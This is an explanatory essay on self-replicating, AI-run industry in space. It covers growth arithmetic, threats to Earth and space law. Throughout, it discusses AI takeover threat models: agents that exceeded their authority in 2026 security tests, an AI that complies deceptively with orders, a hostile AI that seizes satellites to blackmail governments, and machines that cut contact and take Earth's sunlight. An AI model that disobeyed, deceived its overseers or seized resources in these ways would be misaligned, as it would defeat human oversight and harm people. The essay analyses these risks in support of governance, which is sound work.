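In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authority by breaking into outside organisations' computers during security tests. These incidents are good evidence that agents given a task can ignore limits their makers thought were in place. They do not show that the agents had lasting aims, wanted independence or would have cut contact. The tests called for hacking, and some were badly set up. People could still shut the agents down, though this might take much longer on Mars.

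Operators could test a settlement's obedience by giving orders that would set the machines back and checking the results with cameras the AI did not control. For example, they could order the AI to close a robot factory for a week. If it refused, they would learn that it was disobedient while they might still be able to act. Compliance would be weaker evidence, because an AI that expected to reopen the factory might close it for a week but refuse to close it for good.

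## What would an independent machine civilisation mean for humanity?

A machine civilisation that needed nothing from Earth might stay under human rule, rule over people, live alongside them or merge with them. Freitas and Gilbreath listed these four outcomes in 1982 and said nobody knew which to expect. They found merging the most exciting. They also quoted Wesley, who wrote in 1974 that machines were a form of life competing with carbon-based life and would make it extinct.

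Wesley's prediction holds only if people and machines need the same things. Two kinds of finch can share an island if one eats seeds and the other eats insects. Robots can do without air, soil and mild weather, and nearly all the sunlight and metal they could use is far from Earth. A small machine settlement would therefore barely compete with people, but a very large one might, so the risk to people depends on how large it could grow.

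### Could people stay in charge?

People could stay in charge if their safeguards kept working after the settlement became independent. Human rule might also limit how much of the Solar System industry used up. In *On Eating the Sun*, an online discussion about taking the Sun apart for its energy and material, one reader argued that even a vaguely democratic society probably wouldn't do it, because most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies. The reader thought that if humanity did dismantle the Sun, it would probably be for a very bad reason, such as a fanatical dictatorship gaining power.

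A settlement that restrained its growth would fall behind others that did not. Suppose two settlements start at the same size. One is run by people and doubles every two years, because they protect some sites and debate how to use the rest. The other belongs to machines and doubles every year. After 20 years, the machines' settlement would be 1,024 times as large as the other.

Human rule could also be wrong if the machines could suffer. Freitas and Gilbreath asked whether intelligent and sensitive robots would be legal persons, and therefore slaves. They pointed out that modern law, unlike Roman law, does not let parents enslave their children. They also asked whether robots more sensitive than people should have greater rights. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything, so people could control a million robots for a century without knowing whether they were making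 them suffer.

### Could a machine economy outgrow Earth's?

A settlement could start far smaller than Earth's industry and still overtake it by doubling faster. If Earth's industry has mass E and doubles every A years, and the settlement has mass S and doubles every B years, the two are equal after

t = log₂(E/S) / (1/B − 1/A)

years. People have made roughly a trillion tonnes of buildings, roads and machines, and that total has been doubling about every 20 years. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would match it in about 35 years. If the seed took five years to double, it would need about 220 years, and if it took 20 years it would never catch up. Mass is a crude measure, because most of Earth's trillion tonnes is concrete, sand and gravel. A settlement that made mostly computers could overtake Earth in computing much sooner.

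People would not necessarily be worse off if a machine civilisation's economy outgrew theirs. New Zealand's economy is tiny beside China's, and New Zealanders live well. The danger is that the machine civilisation could take what it wanted, or make decisions about the Solar System without consulting humans.

Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, thinks a single group or AI could take control of humanity's long-term future at any of three stages. The first is on Earth, where somebody might come to dominate through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody does, competition moves into the Solar System, where the winner would capture the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm, an enormous number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If several powers end up sharing the Sun, they then compete for other stars.

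Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30 per cent, leaving almost nothing for the last stage. He worries mainly about a company, a country or some other small group seizing control, but an AI-run settlement with its own industry would have the same opportunity.

Some of Stone's readers doubted that the contest would need to leave Earth. One argued that anybody who could build self-replicating industry on an asteroid could also build it on Earth, where every rival would be racing to do the same. A year's lead might be decisive, so nobody would let a rival gain one. Another suspected that Earth has room for so much growth that one side could win without going to space. A third thought Stone was underestimating the engineering, and said today's research papers are as far from a self-copying factory in deep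 space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant.

Stone replied that growth on Earth would eventually slow, and that a weaker competitor could overtake the leader by starting on a swarm early. In his model, if one side spent $500 million on the first collectors, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

Energy gives a rough idea of how much room for growth each place has. People now use about 20 terawatts. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, so human energy use could double about 13 times before it equalled that amount. The Sun's whole output would allow about 44 doublings.

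Thirteen doublings of energy use are enough for one rival to pull far ahead on Earth. If two rivals started level, and one doubled its energy use every year and the other every two years, the faster one would use about 90 times as much energy as the other after 13 years. The readers are therefore probably right that a contest between fast-growing rivals could end before either had much need for space.

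But people would have good reasons to stop well short of 13 doublings. Covering the continents with solar panels would leave no room for farms. Nuclear power would add heat to the planet, and after six doublings this would warm it about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have put into the air. Machines on Mercury or among the asteroids would have no people nearby to object to their growth. Stone's case for space is strongest if people on Earth choose to limit their own growth and the machines do not.

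### How long would it take to use up a planet?

One of Stone's readers worked out how long it might take to turn Mercury into machinery and solar collectors. Mercury has a mass of roughly 10²³ kilograms. Suppose the industry starts with 10⁹ kilograms, or a million tonnes. It has to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, which means multiplying by ten 14 times. Each multiplication by ten takes about 3.32 doublings, so the whole job takes

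14 × 3.32 ≈ 47 doublings.

With a doubling every month, this takes about four years. A 100-tonne seed like the one in NASA's 1980 design would have to grow by 18 orders of magnitude, which takes about 60 doublings.

| Doubling time | From a million tonnes | From 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| One month | About 4 years | About 5 years |
| Six months | About 23 years | About 30 years |
| One year | About 47 years | About 60 years |
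| Five years | About 230 years | About 300 years |

Starting size matters far less than doubling time. The larger industry is 10,000 times the size of the seed, but if both double every year, it finishes only about 13 years earlier. Nobody has measured the doubling time of any real factory of this kind.

The example ignores heat. Lifting all of Mercury's material out of the planet's gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes. If a tenth of that became waste heat at the surface, spread evenly over four years, the surface would have to reach about 4,000 degrees Celsius to radiate it away. Over 47 years, it would still have to reach about 2,000 degrees. Rock melts well below both temperatures, so the four-year figure is unrealistic for a planet unless the machines could carry most of the heat away to enormous radiators.

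Asteroids would be easier to take apart because they are cold and widely scattered and have hardly any gravity. But all the asteroids in the main belt together have less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass.

Materials might run short before heat became a problem. Stone suggests the limit could be a rare ingredient of the machines' computers, or argon for their engines. The example also assumes full closure throughout, because even a tiny share of imports would be impossible to supply on this scale.

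If growth continued, people could easily overlook it until late. An industry that doubled every year would have used only about 0.1 per cent of Mercury ten years before it used up the whole planet.

### Could it attack Earth?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would make humanity less safe. He points out that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. This counters a common argument from supporters of expansion, who often say that people need space technology to deflect dangerous asteroids. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits Earth about once in 500,000 years. If the chance of somebody aiming one at Earth were even one in 100,000 each year, the technology would create five times as much danger as it could remove.

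Deudney also stresses the military advantage of space. Forces in orbit can watch and reach any point on the ground, while people on the ground need large rockets to reach them. Launching a kilogram clear of the Moon takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed to launch it clear of Earth. Spacecraft can also change course or hide behind a moon, whereas anybody can calculate Earth's position centuries ahead.

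Distance would give people on Earth some protection. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes Deudney's warning that giant lasers might deliver destructive energy across the inner Solar System about as quickly as a ballistic missile crosses Earth. He thinks the outer Solar System is too far for such sudden attacks. The essay replies that a delay might not matter if the energy still arrived, but it leaves open whether weapons could work over interstellar distances.

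An asteroid would give much more warning than a laser. It would probably take months or years to arrive. Astronomers already track nearly all the asteroids wider than a kilometre that come near Earth, so they would have a good chance of noticing if one changed course. People have also begun to learn how to deflect asteroids. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into a small asteroid and altered its orbit.

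A defence would still need ships ready to launch, and the side with more industry in space could probably launch more of them. The danger Deudney describes is therefore modest while a settlement is small, but it becomes serious if the machines already have more industry in space than people do.

Taking over satellites would be a weaker threat. A hostile AI that controlled several hundred commercial satellites but had nothing on the ground could disrupt air travel, phone networks and television, and might blackmail some governments for a while. But satellites carry less than 5 per cent of the world's communications, and operators of most essential services could switch to backups within hours or weeks. Losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, but the AI still couldn't hold territory or govern anyone. Satellites would be far more useful to an AI that already had factories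 or human allies on Earth.

A machine civilisation would also need a reason to attack. *Space settlement and the time of perils* describes an old disagreement about trade, which gives countries a reason to keep the peace but also something to fight over. Bolivia and Bhutan have little to do with each other, and they do not go to war. Similarly, a settlement that had cut contact with Earth might ignore it. It would have a reason to attack only if it feared a first strike from Earth or wanted something Earth had.

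### Would the machines leave Earth its sunlight?

The most obvious thing that both sides would want is sunlight. The Sun shines equally in all directions, and Earth intercepts only a small disc of that light. Its share is

R² / (4d²)

where R is Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. This comes to about one part in 2.2 billion. Machines that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth's share alone, and some people conclude that they would leave it.

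In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that the machines would not have a reason to spare Earth just because doing so would use little of what they have. He compares them to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion, of which the same fraction is $77. Arnault could send any stranger $77 without noticing, but he would have to want to, and his wealth has very little to do with whether he does.

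People might hope to trade with the machines for the sunlight. David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either job. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, then without trade Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 buns, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

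The calculation assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Freedonia might do even better by seizing the land and using it more productively. Suppose people could turn Earth's sunlight into goods worth 10 units to the machines, while the machines could turn the same sunlight into goods worth 1,000. The machines would then get 10 units by trading with people, but 1,000 by taking the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares people to horses, which could still work after cars arrived, but whose work was not always worth the price of their hay.

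Another hope is that the machines would be easygoing and stop after taking a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky thinks that companies would not be satisfied with such an AI, because a more persistent one would earn them more money. An easygoing AI might also build an ambitious one to save itself effort. These arguments are strong for the AI industry as a whole but weaker for a single settlement, whose designers could choose a final size and build the machines to stop there. However, one settlement without such a limit could eventually outgrow all the others.

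Yudkowsky makes clear that his argument is narrower than his title suggests. He is refuting only the idea that the size of the Solar System would protect people from machines that did not care about them. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accepted that its size would not protect people if the machines did not care. Whether the machines would care remains in dispute.

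The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that machines might care about people very slightly, and that this could be enough for humanity to survive. The arithmetic partly supports him. If machines left humanity a billionth of the Sun's output, that would be about twice the sunlight Earth receives. A trillionth would be less than Earth receives, but still about 380 terawatts, nearly 20 times the power people use today.

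Keeping people alive would mean giving up far less energy than sparing Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. Machines that cared slightly about humanity might therefore put everyone in sealed habitats and use Earth's sunlight for something else. Freitas and Gilbreath quote Burhoe, who asked in 1971 whether people would become the "household pets" of a new computer kingdom.

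Machines collecting rock and metal would give up much more by leaving Earth alone than machines collecting only sunlight, because Earth contains about half of all the material in the four rocky planets. However, Earth's strong gravity makes it hard to dismantle. Removing a kilogram from Earth would take about seven times as much energy as removing one from Mercury, so the machines would probably dismantle other bodies first.

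Machines might also preserve Earth out of curiosity. This would be weak protection, because a curious machine might be satisfied with keeping a few forests and a detailed record of the rest.

Coexistence would be easy at first, because a settlement that used as much energy as Earth's industry does today would use only a tiny part of the Sun's light. Even if its energy use doubled every year, the settlement would take another 44 years to use all of that light. Several peaceful decades would therefore be weak evidence that the machines would leave Earth alone once their energy use had grown enough for them to want Earth's share of the light.

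### Could people and machines merge?

Freitas and Gilbreath imagined people living inside a vast habitat that would build a copy of itself whenever the population filled it or needed more energy than it could supply. They compared this partnership to the one between flowering plants and the insects that pollinate them. Humanity would have to become part of a larger system, but it could then survive the loss of any one planet or, eventually, any one star.

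In practice, such a partnership might be hard to tell from machine rule. The residents would depend on the machines to breathe, like the settlers on Mars discussed earlier. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a joke in which an alien biologist in Los Angeles takes cars for the dominant species and people for their detachable brains. The biologist would be wrong, because drivers decide where the cars go. A useful test of a merged civilisation would be whether the people in it could still change how the habitat worked, or leave.

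People could also merge with machines by altering themselves. According to Centauri Dreams' *Starflight* (2013), Martin Rees expects settlers on Mars to re-engineer their own bodies, and thinks this might begin a post-human era. Any human crews that later left for other stars would be heavily modified, but he thinks the travellers would more likely be non-biological and suited to long, solitary journeys.

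These changes could happen gradually, without anyone deciding to hand over to machines. A settler might accept a gene for resisting radiation, and her grandchildren might accept implants that let them work outside without a suit. Each change would be a sensible response to life on Mars, but the resulting population could have little in common with people on Earth and be unwilling to take their advice.

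### What would be lost if machines settled the rest of space?

Some people would be glad to see machines take over. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants. He expected people to benefit from their work for a while and then fade away like aged parents, while the machines set out on their own. Freitas and Gilbreath likewise described self-replicating machines as our offspring. They thought humanity was either a "waystation" in evolution or a dead end, and that sending out such machines was one way to avoid being a dead end.

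The main worry, which the comparison with children leaves out, is that a machine civilisation might have no conscious experience, even if it built cities and telescopes around a million stars. Parents, by contrast, can be confident that their children have feelings, and can expect to share at least some of their values. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), also by Stone, counts a lack of experience among the ways a galactic civilisation could lose its value, along with a gradual drift of its values and the creation of suffering on an enormous scale.

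Observers might never find out whether the machines had feelings. An AI trained on human writing could describe joy and boredom convincingly whether or not it felt them. Machines with feelings could still spend their time on aims people would find pointless, such as endlessly building more factories.

Philosophers disagree about how much would be lost if unfeeling machines filled the galaxy. Some think it is a real loss when happy lives that could have existed never do. On that view, this could be one of the worst outcomes imaginable, because the machines would take the place of an immense number of good lives. Others think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who never exist miss nothing. On their view, the machines would do no harm if they spared Earth.

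Even some of the strongest critics of AI companies would welcome the right kind of machine successors. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes their hope that life from Earth, including superhuman machine minds, will eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". They object that companies are building such minds so hastily that humanity may not survive. They therefore disagree with Moravec mainly about whether any kind of machine would be acceptable, and less about whether machines should go to the stars.

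### Should anyone send self-replicating machines to the stars?

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that humanity is alone in the galaxy because nobody has seen a self-replicating probe from another civilisation. He reasoned that any civilisation that could travel between stars would send out a probe that built copies of itself from the material it found on arrival. The copies would travel on and do the same, reaching every star in the galaxy within about 300 million years. The galaxy is more than 10 billion years old, so the probes of any older civilisation should be here by now.

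The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that Tipler had underestimated how fast such machines would multiply. Unless something stopped them, the machines would consume much of the galaxy. Sagan and Newman argued that a sensible civilisation would foresee this, refuse to build such machines and destroy any it found, so the absence of probes did not prove that no civilisations existed.

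Sagan and Newman were right about how quickly the machines could multiply. The stars in our galaxy have a combined mass of about 10⁴¹ kilograms, and a 100-tonne machine would need only about 120 doublings to match it. The machines' progress would depend almost entirely on how fast they could travel. But Sagan and Newman's reply works only if every civilisation is sensible, or if the sensible ones catch all the others' probes in time.

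Freitas has suggested that both sides assumed the machines would be more capable than real ones probably would be. Probes that copied themselves only occasionally might have little visible effect, and astronomers have not searched the asteroid belt closely enough to rule out a few small ones. The lack of any sign of such probes is therefore poor evidence about what a machine civilisation from Earth would do.

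Sagan and Newman's weak point, that a single reckless civilisation could be enough, is the centre of Stone's case against interstellar travel. Settlements around different stars would be too far apart to govern one another. If each of N independent settlements has a chance p of starting a disaster that destroys them all, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in a million over some long period. With 1,000 settlements the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent. With a million it is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is more than 99.99 per cent. Spreading out protects a civilisation from local accidents such as an asteroid impact, but it makes this kind of disaster more likely.

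The argument works only if some disasters could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. Stone's candidates include self-replicating weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. He is sure that self-replicating machines are possible and gives them a 75 per cent chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation. He gives vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible and is sure that, if it is, it could end a galactic civilisation. He thinks that only a government that sees everything and cannot be overthrown could prevent such disasters, and he concedes that this sounds authoritarian.

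Stone's readers objected that an advanced civilisation could probably detect hostile machines and destroy them before they multiplied very far. They also argued that vacuum decay might be possible in theory but impossible for anyone to start, and that settlers could take AI monitors with them to stop anyone from trying. The first two objections seem to reduce the danger a good deal, but vacuum decay would be so destructive that even a small chance of it would matter. The monitors would help only if they stayed loyal for millions of years.

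The formula also assumes that the settlements act independently, which might be less true of machines than of people. If every star had a copy of the same carefully tested AI, the copies would tend to make the same choices, and a million of them might be little more dangerous than one. But every copy would also share any flaw in the original. The copies would also become less alike as they learned and made errors, and since a message can take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, nobody could correct them quickly.

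## What does space law say, and what new rules are proposed?

International space law makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, but it was written with rockets and satellites launched from Earth in mind. The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and four later treaties fill in the details (United Nations, 2002).

### The Outer Space Treaty

Five of the treaty's articles matter most for a robot settlement.

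- Article II: no country may appropriate any part of space, including the Moon and Mars, by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.
- Article VI: each state is responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need its "authorization and continuing supervision".
- Article VII: a state is liable for damage to other countries and their people by an object that it launches, that it pays someone else to launch, or that leaves from its territory or facility.
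- Article VIII: the state that registers a launched object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, including on another world.
- Article IX: a state must consult other countries before it goes ahead with anything that it has reason to believe could cause harmful interference with their activities.

Article IX lets other countries request consultations but not veto a project. Article II bans national appropriation, but a company could fill a region with machines without claiming to own the ground. A million factories the size of NASA's 1980 design would cover more than 11,000 square kilometres, about the area of Qatar. Other countries could argue that this was appropriation by occupation, and the company's government could answer that the treaty lets everyone use space freely.

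### A factory that copies itself

Suppose an American company launches a seed factory from Florida, and the United States registers it. On Mars, the factory builds a copy of itself from local rock, the copy builds another, and so on. Years later, one of the copies digs too close to a French research station, and the station collapses.

The factory launched from Florida is a space object, but its copies may not be. The treaties never properly define "space object", and the Liability Convention of 1972 says only that the term includes the object's component parts and its launch vehicle. An extension bolted to the original factory might count as a component, but a separate factory 50 kilometres away almost certainly would not.

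Article VIII offers some support for including the copies. It protects the ownership of objects launched into space, "including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body", so the drafters expected building on other worlds. But the phrase describes launched objects, so it fits a base assembled from imported parts better than one made of Martian rock. It also appears only in the sentence on ownership, while the sentence on jurisdiction mentions only launched objects.

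Legal scholars have not settled how the law treats objects made in space. Muzyka (2023), in *Space Products and Space-Made Products*, writes that the law recognises them in much the same way as ordinary space objects. Mineiro and Lal (2014), in *Legal Uncertainties Related to Additive Manufacturing in Space*, were less sure, and knew of no country that had registered an object made in space. They thought the law could treat a 3D-printed tool that stays inside a space station like any other equipment on board. A product released into space is a harder case, because it could damage other countries' property. The United States has registered objects released from the International Space Station, which suggests that a station can be a launch "facility" and that releasing a product from it can be a launch. A factory built on Mars as a copy of another fits neither case well, because it is not on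 board anything and has never left the ground.

If the copies contained chips from Earth, a lawyer could at least argue that parts of each one had been launched. That argument would not apply at full closure, when no parts would be shipped from Earth.

The status of the copies also affects who has jurisdiction over them. Tăiatu and Hobe explain in *Registration of Space Objects* that a state must register an object to retain jurisdiction and control over it under Article VIII. If the United States could not register the copies, it would need another legal basis for giving them orders.

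Perry (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, finds that existing law mostly does not cover accidents that involve no object launched from Earth, and assesses three possible reforms. The first would extend a country's law to its nationals in space. Robots have no nationality, so they would presumably come under the law of their owner's country, which would be hard to apply if the owner were a company that dissolved. The second would adapt the registration system, perhaps by putting everything a registered factory builds on the same country's register. This looks like the simplest solution for factories that copy themselves, although officials would depend on the machines to report each new copy. The third would let space communities develop their own legal systems. That might suit a town of people, but it could leave machines to make the rules in a settlement with no people.

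Even a state with undisputed jurisdiction may be unable to enforce it. Aoki (2010), in *In Search of the Current Legal Status of the Registration of Space Objects*, notes that a state with jurisdiction and control under the treaties often cannot revoke a licence or impose a penalty, because it lacks control in practice.

### Who would pay for the damage?

The Liability Convention has different rules for different victims.

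| What a space object damages | When the launching state must pay |
|---|---|
| People or property on the ground on Earth, or aircraft in flight | Even if nobody was at fault, unless the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence |
| Another country's space object, or people and property on board | Only if the launching state, or people it is responsible for, were at fault |
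| The launching state's own citizens | Never under the convention, so they have to rely on national law |
| A foreign astronaut walking on Mars | No specific rule, only the general principle in Article VII |

Even if the copy counted as a space object, France would still have to prove fault. This might be easy if the company's engineers had skipped a safety test. But if a well-tested AI made a decision nobody could have foreseen, France might find no person to blame, and the convention has no rule about faults in a machine's judgement.

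The procedure is also slow. France would have a year to present its claim through diplomats. If another year of talks failed, either country could ask for a three-member commission, which should decide within a further year. Its decision would be binding only if both countries had agreed to that; otherwise it would be a recommendation. An industry that doubled every year could grow eightfold in those three years.

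France would have a better argument under Article VI, which covers national activities whether or not they involve a launched object. Building factories on Mars is an activity of an American company, whatever the legal status of the copies, so the United States would be responsible for it. However, Article VI contains no procedure for working out compensation.

### What would supervision mean?

Article VI requires "continuing" supervision but does not explain what that involves. A reasonable reading is that the government must receive regular reports, check them and be able to order changes, since the light delay and the blackouts at solar conjunction make it impractical to watch every movement. If a factory stopped following instructions, this supervision would be impossible, and the United States might be in breach of the treaty with no way to correct it.

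The government would have the most power before the launch, when it could refuse authorisation unless the factory had the kinds of technical controls discussed earlier. Mineiro and Lal recommend that states check whether their laws allow them to supervise manufacturing in space.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives parties the right to inspect each other's stations, installations and equipment on other worlds, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. The article does not mention launching, so it should also cover copies that robots build of themselves there. However, no country can currently send an inspector to Mars.

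### The Artemis Accords, national laws and licences

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and its partners began signing in 2020, set out principles for exploring the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They may also declare temporary safety zones around their operations. More than 40 countries have signed, according to *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Perry points out that the Accords are not binding and add little to existing law, and that China and Russia, which have a rival lunar programme with its own rules, have not signed them. A country that broke the Accords might lose its place in joint missions, but nobody could take it to court.

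Countries can enforce their own space laws, but only within their jurisdiction. A 2015 American law gives citizens and companies property rights in the space resources they obtain, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own laws. An American court could protect a company's title to Martian metal against an American rival, but a Chinese court might not recognise that title. These laws encourage companies to extract resources and do little to limit how much they take. The 1979 Moon Agreement was meant to do more by declaring the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind", but the biggest space powers did not join.

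Licences give a government more direct power over a company. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio. In early 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The FCC can refuse frequencies, attach conditions and fine a company that breaks them. However, its rules mainly cover radio interference and debris, so a licence would not show that anyone had examined the aims of the AI on board. A factory built on Mars would not need a launch licence.

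In the 2020 terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet business, SpaceX asked customers to recognise Mars as a "free planet" where no government on Earth has authority or sovereignty. Under the terms, disputes on Mars would be resolved using principles that the settlers establish themselves.

The part about sovereignty agrees with Article II. The part about authority does not fit the rest of the treaty, because the United States keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers and must supervise American companies wherever they operate. A contract between a company and its customers cannot cancel those duties. At most, the clause might determine how the company and a customer on Mars would settle a billing dispute.

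### Proposals for new rules

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse want governments to agree on limits to the use of space before AI speeds up technological progress. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century's worth of progress in less than a decade, which might let whoever was ahead win the race for resources in space. They suggest banning the ownership or use of some space resources, or requiring UN approval first. They would also require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Few governments care about such missions yet, so a clause on them might meet little opposition.

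The limits could be temporary or conditional. For example, they might apply only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. If it then doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would match Earth's in less than seven years. That is little time to negotiate a treaty, so governments would need to agree on the rules beforehand and have them take effect at 1 per cent.

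MacAskill's essay *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, recommends that major new laws expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless governments renew them. He cites as a precedent Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and these took effect four years after that.

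80,000 Hours wants governments to decide in advance how to allocate property in space and resolve disputes over it, because unclear rules could encourage a reckless race. It warns against making companies share everything they find, which would leave them little reason to go. It also suggests requiring uncrewed missions to have some way of responding to messages from Earth after launch, so that a settlement could change course if the world agreed that it should. This proposal comes closest to addressing the risk that a settlement cuts contact, though a working receiver would not guarantee that the machines obeyed.

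Richards and colleagues call for an international standard for AI in space, based on NASA's existing ethical framework. AI systems would need reliable fail-safes, a way to shut them down completely, and records that investigators could read. Independent auditors would regularly check a central registry of approved systems. A person would always have to be closely involved where an AI controlled weapons or life support. Because of the signal delay between Earth and Mars, this person would often have to be on site, so the standard would be hard to meet in a Martian base that robots ran before any crew arrived. Richards and colleagues accept that human oversight becomes less reliable as AI systems grow more complex.

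### Would new rules work?

Competition between states is a serious obstacle to limiting industry on Mars. If the United States limited its factories there and China did not, China could end up with far more industry. MacAskill replies that cooperation is easier when rivals can respond to each other's behaviour year after year than when they decide only once. A country could pledge to build only a certain amount as long as the other did the same. He thinks this is more practical for factories and power stations than for software, because other countries can see them being built. On Mars, those countries would need their own satellites in orbit around the planet to check.

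Early rules may also be poorly suited to later activities in space. Perry writes that the countries that negotiated the liability rules were mostly worried about pieces of foreign spacecraft falling on their territory, and the rules have barely changed since. 80,000 Hours raises the opposite possibility, that later decisions will override whatever governments agree now. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted nearly 60 years, which is some evidence against this, but it also shows how long a poorly suited rule can remain in force.

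Expiry dates would deal with outdated rules, but they could undermine another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think rivals should make agreements while nobody knows who will lead, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting them all. By the time an agreement expired, the leader would know it was ahead and might refuse to renew it. Governments could reduce this problem by letting the detailed rules expire but making the promise to share resources permanent.

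Some people want to settle space to escape government on Earth, and they would object to most of these rules. 80,000 Hours answers that settlements could have a lot of independence in the long run, even if countries agreed on how the first ones should begin.

Enforcement is the hardest problem. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice. If it gave notice on the day a ship left for Mars, and the journey took a typical length of time, it would be free of its obligations about six months after the ship landed. Companies could also register their spacecraft in whichever country had the weakest rules, as shipowners do. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that clear law would still help, because other countries would be more likely to stop an illegal seizure of resources while they could.

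Governments can enforce rules against a company because its staff, bank accounts and launch sites are on Earth. They could fine it or refuse its next launch if its factory exceeded the limits. If the factory no longer needed launches or money, those penalties would still hurt the company, but the factory could keep running.
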